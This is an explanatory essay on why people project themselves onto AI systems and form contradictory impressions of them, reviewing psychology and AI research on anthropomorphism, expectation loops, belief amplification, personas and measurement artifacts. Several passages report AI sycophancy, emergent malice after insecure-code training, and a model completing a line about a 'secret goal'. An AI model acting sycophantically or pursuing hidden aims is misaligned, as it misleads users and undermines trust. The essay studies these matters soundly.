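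The last study tested the reverse effect, whether treating something as human makes people feel they understand it. Forty-two participants watched clips of a puppy, the robot Kismet, Clocky and some moving shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two as a detached scientist would. Afterwards they felt better able to understand and predict the pair they had humanised, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions were accurate. Describing an agent in human terms can therefore make people feel they understand it whether or not the description is right, and the opposite human description might feel just as satisfying the next day.

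The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the samples were small and mostly came from universities, and in most conditions the average participant saw very little mind in the machine. The devices also had little in common with a language model. For example, using the self-contradicting system in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not lead people to see more mind in it, perhaps because wrong answers make a source of facts seem incompetent, whereas unpredictability may make a gadget seem wilful.

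### Estimates of God's beliefs

Waytz and colleagues measured how much mind people see, which is a separate question from what beliefs and aims they put into it. Some of the clearest evidence on the second question comes from research on religion. The philosopher Xenophanes suggested in the sixth century BC that if horses had hands, they would draw their gods as horses. Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) tested a modern version of this idea in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, using surveys, experiments and brain imaging.

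In four surveys, some nationally representative, people gave their own views on social and ethical issues and the views they thought God and other people held. The issues included abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq war, according to a summary on the religious blog Mockingbird, *i like it so god would like it too* (2010). People's own views correlated more closely with their estimates of God's views than with their estimates of anyone else's.

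*The Ultimate Argument from Authority* (2009), a sceptics' blog post from the NESS, points out two other possible explanations for such a correlation. Believers may have learned their moral views from their faith, so that God's supposed beliefs shaped their own, or their culture may have shaped both.

Epley and colleagues addressed this problem with experiments that changed people's own views. In one, they gave participants persuasive arguments for or against affirmative action. According to Mockingbird, people who received the arguments in favour were more likely to say that God favoured the policy too. Church teaching can't explain that difference, because the researchers decided which arguments each person received. The brain-imaging results were consistent with this. *The faces of God in America*, a later paper on Americans' images of God, reports that regions involved in thinking about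 oneself are more active when believers think about God than when they think about other people.

Part of the effect may still come from sound reasoning. Most believers think God is right about moral questions, so if an argument convinces one of them that affirmative action is just, she ought to conclude that God supports it. She has no similar reason to think that her neighbour does. Her own view and the view she attributes to God would therefore be closely linked even if she never used herself as a guide to other minds.

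This matters for AI because few people assume that a chatbot is right about everything. Users can also repeatedly ask a chatbot questions and compare its answers with their predictions, which believers cannot do with God. Both differences suggest that people should project less onto AI systems than onto God. This fits the comparison by He and colleagues in the first section, where people's own choices were linked slightly less closely to their predictions for GPT-4o than to their predictions for other people. The link is closer for God than for other people.

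In the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, Epley and colleagues qualify their conclusion by saying that God's presumed beliefs may still guide people who are uncertain of their own. The same probably holds for AI systems, since someone with no settled view on a question has little to project and is more likely to form an impression from the system's output.

### What people expect an AI system to choose

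In their study of economic choices, He and colleagues distinguish two errors. Anthropomorphic projection is overestimating how closely an AI system's choices match human preferences in general. Self projection is overestimating how closely they match one's own preferences, and it corresponds to what the earlier sections call projection. Someone could make only the first error, for instance by expecting the system to behave like an average person whom she does not resemble.

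To measure anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues asked whether people's average prediction lay closer to what people choose or to what the model chooses. With P for the average prediction, Y for the model's average choice and X for people's average choice, the score is:

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

A score of 1 means the prediction matched the model, and 0 means it matched people's own choices. In one problem, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They gave 27.3 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. The prediction was 17.3 tokens from the model's choice and only 4.4 from people's own average, for a score of 0.20. Scores across the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

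The score is flawed because it measures distance but not direction. In one gambling problem, people wagered 32.0 tokens on average and the model wagered 11.8, yet participants predicted that the model would wager 36.5. They expected the model to be bolder than they were when it was much more cautious, and the score was still 0.15. In the other eight problems, the average prediction moved from people's own choices towards the model's, but fell well short.

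The size of these errors also depends on the model. He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without writing out any reasoning, and did not tell participants which model they were predicting. A system that reasons first might choose differently, which would make the same predictions more or less accurate.

To measure self projection, He and colleagues calculated how much a participant's prediction rose with her own choice. The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the problem with 100 tokens, participants who gave ten more tokens tended to predict that the model would give about 3.5 more. All participants were predicting the same average choice by the same model, which had no information about them, so the differences between their predictions came from the participants.

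This pattern is unlikely to arise simply because some people prefer high numbers. For a giving problem that participants had not faced themselves, the amounts they had given in other giving problems explained between 10 and 18 per cent of the variation in their predictions, while the amounts they had wagered in the gambling problems explained less than 4 per cent.

He and colleagues suggest two reasons why people do this. They may believe that developers design these systems to behave like humans, or they may find the prediction so difficult that they fall back on a simple default. A person who knows nothing else about a system trained on human writing can reasonably treat her own choice as one piece of evidence about it, but people give that evidence too much weight.

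According to the three-factor theory, experience should weaken the default, as it does when children learn about animals. A study by He and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants with more experience of generative AI projected about as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate. But using a chatbot to draft emails teaches people little about how it would divide money with a stranger, and the study gave participants no feedback to learn from, so its results don't rule out that relevant experience helps. Participants still projected when promised about ten cents for each close prediction.

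People also judge an AI system's competence by human standards. In a 2024 study cited by He and colleagues, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked participants to predict how an agent would do on one task from how it had done on another. Participants predicted well when the agent was a person and poorly when it was a language model. In another 2024 study, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. A system that solves a hard problem and then fails an easy one can therefore seem both brilliant and stupid, partly because people rank the two problems by how hard they are for humans.

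### When a better system makes people worse off

He and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the harm these errors could do. In the model, a person has to choose an action without knowing the details of her situation. She can put effort into studying the details and then choose perfectly, take a default action, or delegate the choice to an AI system with no effort. Her loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal one. If she is prone to anthropomorphic projection, she perceives only a fraction r of the system's true error.

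Suppose, for illustration, that her average loss from the default action is 100, r is 0.5, and the system's choice is always 22 away from the ideal. She believes it is 11 away, which would mean a loss of 11² = 121. That is worse than the default, so she doesn't delegate. The developer then improves the system, and its error falls to 18. She believes the error is 9, which would mean a loss of 81, so she delegates whenever studying the system would mean a larger loss than that. Her true loss from delegating is 18² = 324, over three times the loss from the default. The improvement has harmed her because it led her to rely on a system that was still not good enough.

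Someone who perceived the errors correctly would have delegated to neither version. With a default cost of 100, delegating beats the default only when the system's error is below 10. A person with an r of 0.5 delegates at any error below 20, so she delegates when the default would be better if the error is between 10 and 20. If r is 0.2, roughly the highest accuracy score in the experiment, she makes this mistake at errors from 10 to 50. Once further improvement brings the error below 10, delegating leaves her better off than the default.

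Self projection has a different effect. Suppose the system now suits the average person perfectly, and our user's taste is 15 away from the average. If she projects 40 per cent of that difference onto the system, she believes it will miss her ideal by only 9. She expects a loss of 81 and delegates when studying would mean a larger loss, but she actually loses 15² = 225. Another user, whose taste is 18 away from the average, expects a miss of 10.8 and a loss of about 117. He makes the choice himself and never loses more than 100. In the model, then, a person with more unusual preferences can do better, because the mismatch is large enough for him to notice despite his bias.

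These harms follow from the model's assumptions and were not observed in the experiment, where participants predicted GPT-4o's choices but could not delegate to it. The model also describes only a single decision. A person who delegated repeatedly and saw the results might discover that the system was a poor match and stop.

### How the observer's own results colour the reading

People may also judge an agent by how well they have done while using it. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which participants searched buildings in a simulation with a robot's help. The robot entered each building first, then advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. Participants who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game. The experimenters had scripted the robot's sequence of right and wrong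 advice, so differences in how well participants did came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it.

After the mission, participants rated the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence (for example, whether it was concerned about their welfare) on a seven-point scale. Gurney and colleagues found that participants who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for the version of the robot and how often each person had followed its advice. In the first experiment, 199 people made 24 choices each, and one more correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 0.126 points higher. In the second, 159 people made 45 choices each, and the difference was 0.100 points, or one point for ten more correct choices.

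The evidence was weaker for the other traits. Ability showed a link in the second experiment, but adding it did not significantly improve the statistical model, and too few people had answered the ability questions in the first. Integrity showed a link in the first experiment but not the second. Gurney and colleagues suggest that success may influence judgements of benevolence more than of ability because people see benevolence as part of an agent's character and ability as tied to the situation.

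Gurney and colleagues consider this a bias, since a participant's own decisions are irrelevant to whether the robot meant well. The robot behaved identically towards participants who followed its bad advice and those who ignored it, so its benevolence cannot have differed, even though only those who followed the advice and died suffered from its mistake. The cause of the link is unknown. Participants' moods may have affected their ratings, or some people may have found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. The original researchers did not design the experiments to test any of this, and the results are correlations from a single kind of task.

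These were again different people with different results. But one person can get both good and bad results with the same agent. If success affects her judgement in the same way, she could find the agent considerate on Monday and indifferent on Tuesday, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

### How one person could reach opposite readings

A simple formula shows how much projection it would take to produce opposite readings. Suppose that an observer's estimate of a trait is a weighted average of her own position and the evidence:

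estimate = w × own position + (1 − w) × evidence

The weight w is the share of the estimate that the observer bases on herself. In this example, again with illustrative numbers, the trait is candour, scored from 0 to 10, and the evidence from the agent's replies points to 5. One observer is very frank and rates herself 9, while another usually tells people what they want to hear and rates himself 1.

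| Weight on oneself (w) | Estimate by the frank observer | Estimate by the tactful observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

With a weight w of 0.6, the frank observer thinks the agent is candid and the tactful one thinks it is a flatterer, although both have read the same replies. With a weight of 0.1, they nearly agree. If all observers have the same evidence, w is also the slope that relates their estimates to their own positions. For economic choices, He and colleagues measured slopes of 0.15 to 0.49. If people project candour about as much as they project generosity, those slopes would give gaps of 1.2 to 3.9 points on this scale.

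A similar gap could appear within one person, because many people have different standards in different settings. The user with the accounts may be blunt enough at work to tell a colleague that his filing system is a mess, but tactful enough with friends to praise a bad poem because the friend worked hard on it. If the agent praises her filing system and later her poem, she could judge its praise each time by the standard she would have applied herself. With a weight of 0.6, she would rate its candour at 7.4 in the office and 2.6 at home.

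She may conclude that the agent is candid about filing and flattering about poetry. This view is consistent, even if it's wrong, because each trait applies to a different subject, and she could test it by showing the agent a bad filing system. But she contradicts herself if she decides at work that the agent is generally honest with her and at home that it generally tells her what she wants to hear, when its replies have given her no reason to change her mind.

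This route to contradiction is an inference from several findings, and none of the studies above followed one person through it. Epley et al. changed people's own views and found that their estimates of God's views changed too. He et al. studied an AI system but did not change people's preferences. To connect the two findings, researchers could ask people what an AI system would give to a stranger, persuade them to be more or less generous, and then ask them about the same system again. If their predictions followed their new preferences, although the system had done nothing in the meantime, that would be direct evidence that changes in an observer can produce conflicting readings of an unchanged system.

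## How the system's own behaviour supports opposite readings

A language model's replies depend on what users type, which depends partly on what they expect of it. Suppose the user with the accounts suspects the agent of flattery and writes, "Skip the compliments and tell me what's wrong." The agent apologises and lists some faults, and she takes the apology as an admission of flattery. On another day she thanks the agent and asks what it thinks of her new categories. The reply is warm and approving, so the agent seems friendly. Each reply fits the expectation behind her message, and neither shows how the agent would have answered the other message.

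### The expectation loop

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) describes an early test of this loop. The researchers asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with a chatbot that offered mental health support, decide whether they would recommend it to a friend, and rate it. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. They told the first group that the chatbot had no motives, the second that it cared about their well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them.

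Afterwards, 88 per cent of the "caring" group believed that the chatbot was empathetic, and 79 per cent of the "no motives" group believed that it was neutral, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*. Only 44 per cent of those told that it was malicious believed it. Liu suggests that the warning made people form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they were given. Half an hour of ordinary, helpful replies may also have made the warning less believable. The "caring" group rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly, although all the groups used the same chatbot.

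People who believed that the chatbot cared also wrote more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. The opposite happened among people who distrusted it, and the effect on tone grew as the conversation went on. The short videos in Chen and colleagues' experiment affected people's ratings, but a description given before a conversation can also change what the system writes.

Half the participants in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The descriptions had stronger effects with GPT-3. The loop would produce this difference, because GPT-3 can adapt its tone to the user much more than ELIZA can. But GPT-3 is also more fluent, and people may more readily attribute care or malice to a fluent program, so we can't tell from the comparison how much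 of the difference comes from the loop.

A small calculation shows why the system's adaptability matters. Suppose that warmth runs from −5 (hostile) to 5 (caring), and that one user expects a warmth of 3 and another −3. After every reply, each user moves a fifth of the way from her expectation towards the warmth of what she has just read. If the warmth of each reply is g times the user's current expectation, every exchange multiplies the gap between the two users by:

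1 − 0.2 × (1 − g)

| g | How the chatbot replies | Gap after ten exchanges (6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the same neutral tone to everybody | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | Almost as warmly as the user expects | 4.9 |
| 1 | Exactly as warmly as the user expects | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | Slightly more strongly than the user expects | 7.3 |

Two users who disagree about a chatbot will nearly agree after ten exchanges if it treats everybody alike, but if it mirrors its users, they will learn very little however long they talk to it. Their disagreement grows only if the replies exaggerate what each user expresses. The growing difference in the experiment may therefore mean that GPT-3 exaggerated in this way, or just that users took a while to show their expectations in their messages.

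A description can change both how people interpret a reply and which reply they get, and the experiment's ratings combine these effects. Researchers could separate them by giving people the same transcript under each description. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also showed the loop only over a short time, and they call for research on longer use.

Each participant heard only one description, so the experiment produced disagreement between people rather than contradictory attributions by one person. But someone can approach the same chatbot warmly in the morning and suspiciously in the evening, and get transcripts that support opposite readings. The readings are compatible if she adds the condition that the chatbot is warm when she is warm. She is unlikely to think of this unless she notices that her own messages changed.

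### Belief amplification

The same process can affect beliefs about the world. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. "Folie à deux" is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

In their account, the process begins in training. Human raters score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to adjust the model. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it agrees too readily. It also adapts its role to whatever the user has revealed so far. A user who voices a suspicion may then get a fluent, confident reply that supports it. She takes the reply as independent confirmation and writes her next message with more conviction, and that message becomes part of the text the model responds to. The resulting belief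 may be about a colleague or about the chatbot itself, for instance that it understands her as nobody else does.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the mechanism in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another copy played the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work over ten turns. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

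The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show when a real person would object, lose interest or ask a friend. It does show that the chatbot's half of the loop works. For the human half, Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's moods. Two of them have also seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania, though they accept that causes are difficult to infer from such cases. They report little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to a chatbot's influence. In one study, the intelligence people attributed to a chatbot predicted changes in their beliefs about general knowledge better than the consciousness they attributed to it.

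Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can support opposite readings even when the user has no delusions. When a user argues for one side of a question, the chatbot agrees and seems to share her values. If she then argues for the other side, it may agree again, and now it seems to have no values.

The influence can also extend to how people see themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss either personal or impersonal topics with GPT-4o in its default character. Participants described their own personalities before and after the conversation, and GPT-4o filled in a personality questionnaire. After personal conversations, participants' self-descriptions had moved closer to GPT-4o's answers, and therefore to each other's. Longer conversations were associated with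 larger shifts, though people already warming to the chatbot may have chosen to talk for longer. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one with different traits would have changed their self-descriptions in a different direction.

If a user comes to see herself as more like the chatbot, the traits she projects onto it will fit it better, even if she has learned nothing about how it works. Li and colleagues found that people whose self-descriptions moved closer to GPT-4o's enjoyed the conversation more, partly because they perceived its traits more accurately and felt they shared an outlook with it.

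### Many characters from one network

A language model can respond in so many ways because of how developers train it. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in books, web pages and conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants. It has to do the same for the people in a web forum quarrel or a politician giving a speech. A model that predicts all of these well can write in the voices of very different people.

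To make an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model generates the assistant's next turn. In an early version from 2021, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Developers now add a second stage, post-training, which adjusts the model to make helpful, accurate and harmless replies more likely. The assistant is therefore one of many characters the model can produce, and someone has to choose its traits.

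The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers left most of the assistant's character undecided. They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless. An actor given only those three words would not know whether the character has a sense of humour, holds grudges or minds being switched off, and would have to improvise. According to nostalgebraist, almost every noticeable quality of today's assistants is either something people chose early on, perhaps without much thought, or something the models supplied because nobody had specified it. Some of what the models supplied comes from existing writing about AI.

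One of nostalgebraist's examples is the assistant that describes itself as a mere predictor of text. Developers chose that self-description, and it makes the character even less definite, because people usually contrast "merely predicting" with having real preferences. Another example is refusal, where users can't tell whether the model will treat an underspecified character as someone who would comply on a given attempt, whereas a refusal from a fully written character wouldn't surprise anyone who knew the character.

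The essay's evidence is mainly a collection of examples. *Jan's shortform*, an online comment, praises it for bringing together anecdotes and arguments that had been circulating for some time, but objects that it underestimates post-training, the deliberate adjustments developers make to a model. On this view, those adjustments outweigh anything the model has absorbed from stray text about AI. However, several different characters could give the same approved answers during training and differ elsewhere, so strong pressure towards those answers does not determine which character the model ends up with.

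Developers also differ in how fully they specify an assistant's character. In the discussion of *the void*, one reader pointed out that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a long written description of a character, which may make Claude more coherent than other assistants. To test nostalgebraist's argument, the same reader proposed training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote, since Lincoln was a real person with a coherent character. If the Lincoln model lacked the oddities of an invented assistant, the invented character was probably not written well enough.

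### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a similar idea into the persona selection model. They argue that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mainly deal with that character, so its traits are the best guide to what the system will do. They say the idea is not original to them, but they named it and gathered the evidence.

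Some of that evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, training raises the probability of whatever kind of character would have given the trained answer, and somebody who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too. If this explanation is right, the wider malice should not appear when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then merely obedient. When researchers added such requests to nearly the same training examples, the wider malice did not appear.

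Other evidence comes from what assistants write about themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the line with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover. A user who saw the output might think she had exposed a schemer, while Marks and colleagues think the network was completing a familiar role.

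Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or secrecy in human characters. When they strengthened these patterns, the assistant showed the corresponding traits. One pattern seems to encode how assistant-like the current character is. It exists before post-training, and emotional conversations can make the character less assistant-like. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding patterns left over from pre-training than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

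Understanding AI describes the same kind of drift in conversations about AI consciousness and in emotional support. It reports one researcher's suggestion that the drift occurs because developers train some assistants to deny having preferences, although the models do seem to have implicit ones. This tension may make it easier for the model to drop the assistant character and claim to be conscious. If so, a model could flatly deny having any inner life at the start of a conversation and claim to have feelings at the end, and neither statement would be good evidence of what the network is like.

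How much the Assistant explains is still open. Marks and colleagues describe three views:

| View | What the network does | Whether the Assistant's traits explain everything |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Simulates the character and has no goals of its own | Yes |
| Router | Chooses between characters, possibly in a way that serves a goal | Mostly, apart from the choice |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | Plays the character for alien reasons of its own | No |

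Suppose a company trains its system to keep users talking, and the network learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention. On the router view, "it is sincerely kind" may fairly describe the character, while "it is trying to keep me hooked" describes the mechanism that selected it, so both can be true. On the operating system view there is only the character to describe, so the two remarks are much harder to reconcile.

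Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. Outside the dialogue format, their models mostly continue text much as a purely pre-trained model would, which counts against a strong shoggoth view. But there are exceptions. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, it continued with "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The pre-trained version showed no such preference. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing.

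### Whether humans are any different

In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies to nostalgebraist that people are also underspecified. One person can speak as several characters, for example when acting or switching between the language of home and work. People who have to act against their attitudes often change those attitudes afterwards, so behaviour does not simply follow from a fixed inner state. Kind suggests that we may predict our own behaviour much as we predict other people's, and then do what we predicted.

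If this is right, an assistant's shifts of character don't set it apart from us, and they should trouble an observer no more than a colleague who is stern in meetings and silly at parties. Kind accepts that people are less free than models to change character, because emotions and habits constrain them and somebody of average ability can't choose to talk like a genius.

Needs are a stronger constraint. People get hungry, tired and lonely whatever character they are presenting, and they tend to settle on characters that help meet those needs. A colleague who wants a promotion wants it whether he is being stern or silly. An observer who has worked out what a person needs can therefore use the person's behaviour in one setting to predict it in another. Language models have no bodily needs, so an observer has less reason to expect a common motive behind the assistant that checks accounts and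 the pirate in a role-play. Training may create something that has a similar effect, as the coin-flip result suggests, but a user can't assume this as safely as she can assume that a colleague has bodily needs.

### How stable a model's traits are

Assistants' traits do not vary almost at random, as they should if assistants were as empty as the boldest version of the argument implies. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers instructed models to play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), then measured the symptoms repeatedly in separate conversations. Differences between conversations under identical instructions accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in both the models' own answers and observers' ratings. The choice of model accounted for even less, at 0.3 per cent for the models' own answers and 2.6 per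 cent for observers' ratings. Nearly all the variation came from the experimental conditions, above all the assigned persona.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models without an assigned persona also gave almost the same results on repeated personality tests when the prompt was neutral. The results shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described a life event, and the size of the shift depended on the model.

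The wording of instructions can also change how a system answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers under two sets of instructions that were worded differently but had the same meaning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed relatively little. Other models' scores changed more, sometimes in one language but not in another. The rewording also affected whether a model answered a question at all, so the same system could seem frank under one set of instructions and evasive under the other.

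These tests don't reproduce a long conversation well. *CAPE* (2025) points out that most personality tests of language models ignore the preceding conversation, which is where the expectation loop operates. A model that gives the same answers in a hundred fresh conversations can still drift considerably during a single conversation.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A user may ask an assistant whether it is honest, but the answer is a weak guide to what it will do. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers told models to adopt a persona, such as an agreeable one, then gave them personality questionnaires and tests of behaviour. The personas clearly affected the questionnaire answers, but behaviour such as sycophancy and risk-taking mostly did not differ reliably from that of the same models without a persona.

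*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how models rated statements about themselves with what they supported in descriptions of concrete situations. The link was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, so higher self-ratings tended to go with less of the corresponding behaviour. An assistant can therefore describe itself as candid and then flatter the user in its next reply. A user who notices both has observed accurately, but only the flattery is an example of how candidly the assistant behaves. Her beliefs about the assistant contradict each other only if she also takes its self-description at face value.

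Even the self-descriptions may not measure what they seem to. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Such questionnaires contain items worded in opposite directions, so an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". A respondent with a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says, may agree with both.

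On a scale from 1 to 5, where F is the average answer to the items worded towards the trait and R the average answer to those worded against it, the two components are:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

| Respondent | F ("I worry about things") | R ("I keep my cool") | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

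A test with only worry items would give both respondents an anxiety score of 4. A test with only cool-headed items, scored in reverse, would still give the person 4 but the model 2. The model would seem anxious on one test and calm on the other without any change in its behaviour. Meyer and colleagues conclude that a researcher could manufacture a profile for a model by selecting the items.

In the study, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models on the five traits, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. However, 46 of the 56 models were open models, some very small. The ten proprietary models were less biased: their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The figures also concern differences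 between models, so they do not rule out a character that all the models share.

This somewhat weakens the experiment by Li and colleagues, because they measured GPT-4o's personality by having it complete a questionnaire. People's descriptions of themselves did move towards its answers, but those answers may not fully match the personality it showed them in conversation.

Models do differ from one another. Sun, Yin and colleagues showed in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) that a classifier can tell with very high accuracy which model wrote a text, mostly from surface style such as favourite phrases and formatting. A user who switches between two assistants may notice this style and mistake it for character.

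Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences between models that go deeper than style. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They divided the variation in these ratings into four parts: agreement among the models about a word, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, random noise, and a model's distinctive ratings of particular words. An example of the last would be a model rating "gambling" as less moral than the other models did, by more than its general tendency to give low ratings would explain.

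This last part made up 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 to 34.0 per cent across individual scales. It was also coherent, in that a model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from those of other models. So models have individual outlooks that response bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these outlooks affect how models behave in conversation, which is what a user would need to know.

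### Where the contradictions lie

Some contradictions come from the observer. If a user rereads an old conversation in a different mood and finds the agent cold where she once found it kind, only her reading has changed. The expectation loop, in which a user's expectations affect how the agent behaves towards her, is harder to classify. The agent does behave differently when she is warm than when she is suspicious, but a single tendency to respond to her manner explains both behaviours. She sees contradictory traits because she overlooks how the agent's behaviour depends on her own.

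Other contradictions come from the system itself. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised, all in one reply and as the same character. Their best guess is that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions and one that is knowledgeable. Someone reading that reply would have some evidence that the assistant knows basic arithmetic and some evidence that it doesn't.

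Chance can make a system look inconsistent even when its disposition is constant. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so identical requests can get different answers. If a model refuses a borderline request 30 per cent of the time, two identical requests have a 42 per cent chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting different treatment. A user who sees one refusal and one acceptance may call the model both strict and lax. It would be more accurate to say that the model refuses about three times in ten, but a user can't learn that from two attempts.

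Other contradictions arise only because people treat several characters as one, for instance when they call "Claude" scrupulous after it has checked accounts and cruel after it has played a villain. One way to test whether a trait belongs to the persona or the network is to change the written instructions while keeping the request the same. A trait that disappears with the instructions probably belonged to the persona, while one that persists across many different personas is better evidence about the network.

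The user with the accounts could use the same approach to test the praise she took for an attempt to please her. She could submit the same filing system in several new conversations, half with a friendly message and half with a curt one. If the agent praises it only after friendly messages, she has found the loop. If the praise varies between identical messages, the inconsistency is in the system. If the agent praises the filing system every time, but she thinks it sincere on some days and a flatterer on others, the inconsistency is in her judgement.

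## How one person keeps incompatible impressions together

The user with the accounts may never notice that the same praise seems sincere to her on some days and insincere on others, or she may find an explanation that reconciles the two impressions. People do both when they judge one another.

### Opposite traits in people

Asch (1946) argued that people understand each of a person's traits through its relation to the others, and that they need to relate the traits to see the person clearly. Some psychologists thought instead that a general impression caused errors by blurring people's view of individual traits.

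In *Thinking About Persons*, Asch and Zukier (1984) asked people to describe somebody who had two traits that seem to clash, such as "brilliant" and "foolish". People usually managed this, and Asch and Zukier identified six ways they did it. The last column of the table applies each way to an AI system, using invented remarks.

| Pair | How people reconciled the traits | A similar remark about an AI system |
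|---|---|---|
| Brilliant and foolish | Each trait belongs to a different area of life, such as theory and practical matters | "It writes good code but has no common sense" |
| Sociable and lonely | One trait is on the surface and the other underneath | "It sounds cheerful, but there is nobody there" |
| Hostile and dependent | One trait causes the other | "It makes things up because it's so eager to help" |
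| Cheerful and gloomy | Both come from a third trait, moodiness | "It copies whatever mood I'm in" |
| Strict and kind | One trait is a means to the other | "It's kind in order to deceive me" |
| Intelligent and unambitious | Something else explains the combination, such as a past disappointment | "It knows the answer, but the company won't let it say" |

Several of these solutions remove the contradiction by the test in the first section. Somebody who is brilliant at theory but foolish with money has the two traits under different conditions, and somebody who is sociable in company but lonely underneath has them in different respects. But the people in the study had never met the person they were describing and made up explanations to fit two words. Being able to reconcile two traits easily is therefore no evidence that our explanation is true.

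People are more willing to attribute opposite traits to themselves than to others. In the first of four experiments in *Perceiving One's Own Traits and Others'*, Sande, Goethals and Radloff (1988) asked participants to rate themselves and an acquaintance on traits such as "serious" and "carefree". When participants rated each trait separately, they rated themselves higher than the acquaintance on both. When they used a single scale from serious to carefree, they placed themselves nearer the middle than they placed the acquaintance.

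A rating in the middle of the scale could mean "both", "neither" or "moderately serious". Later experiments therefore let participants choose either trait, both or neither, and they chose "both" more often for themselves than for others. They also considered their own behaviour less predictable than other people's. Sande and colleagues suggest that people think of traits as potentials that a situation may or may not bring out. On this view, a person who says she is both serious and carefree isn't contradicting herself, because she means that she is adaptable.

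The last experiment found that people also attribute more traits to those they know and like than to strangers and people they dislike. *Perception of Traits*, a study of 162 undergraduates in Japan, similarly found that students attributed more varied traits to themselves than to their acquaintances, especially those they disliked.

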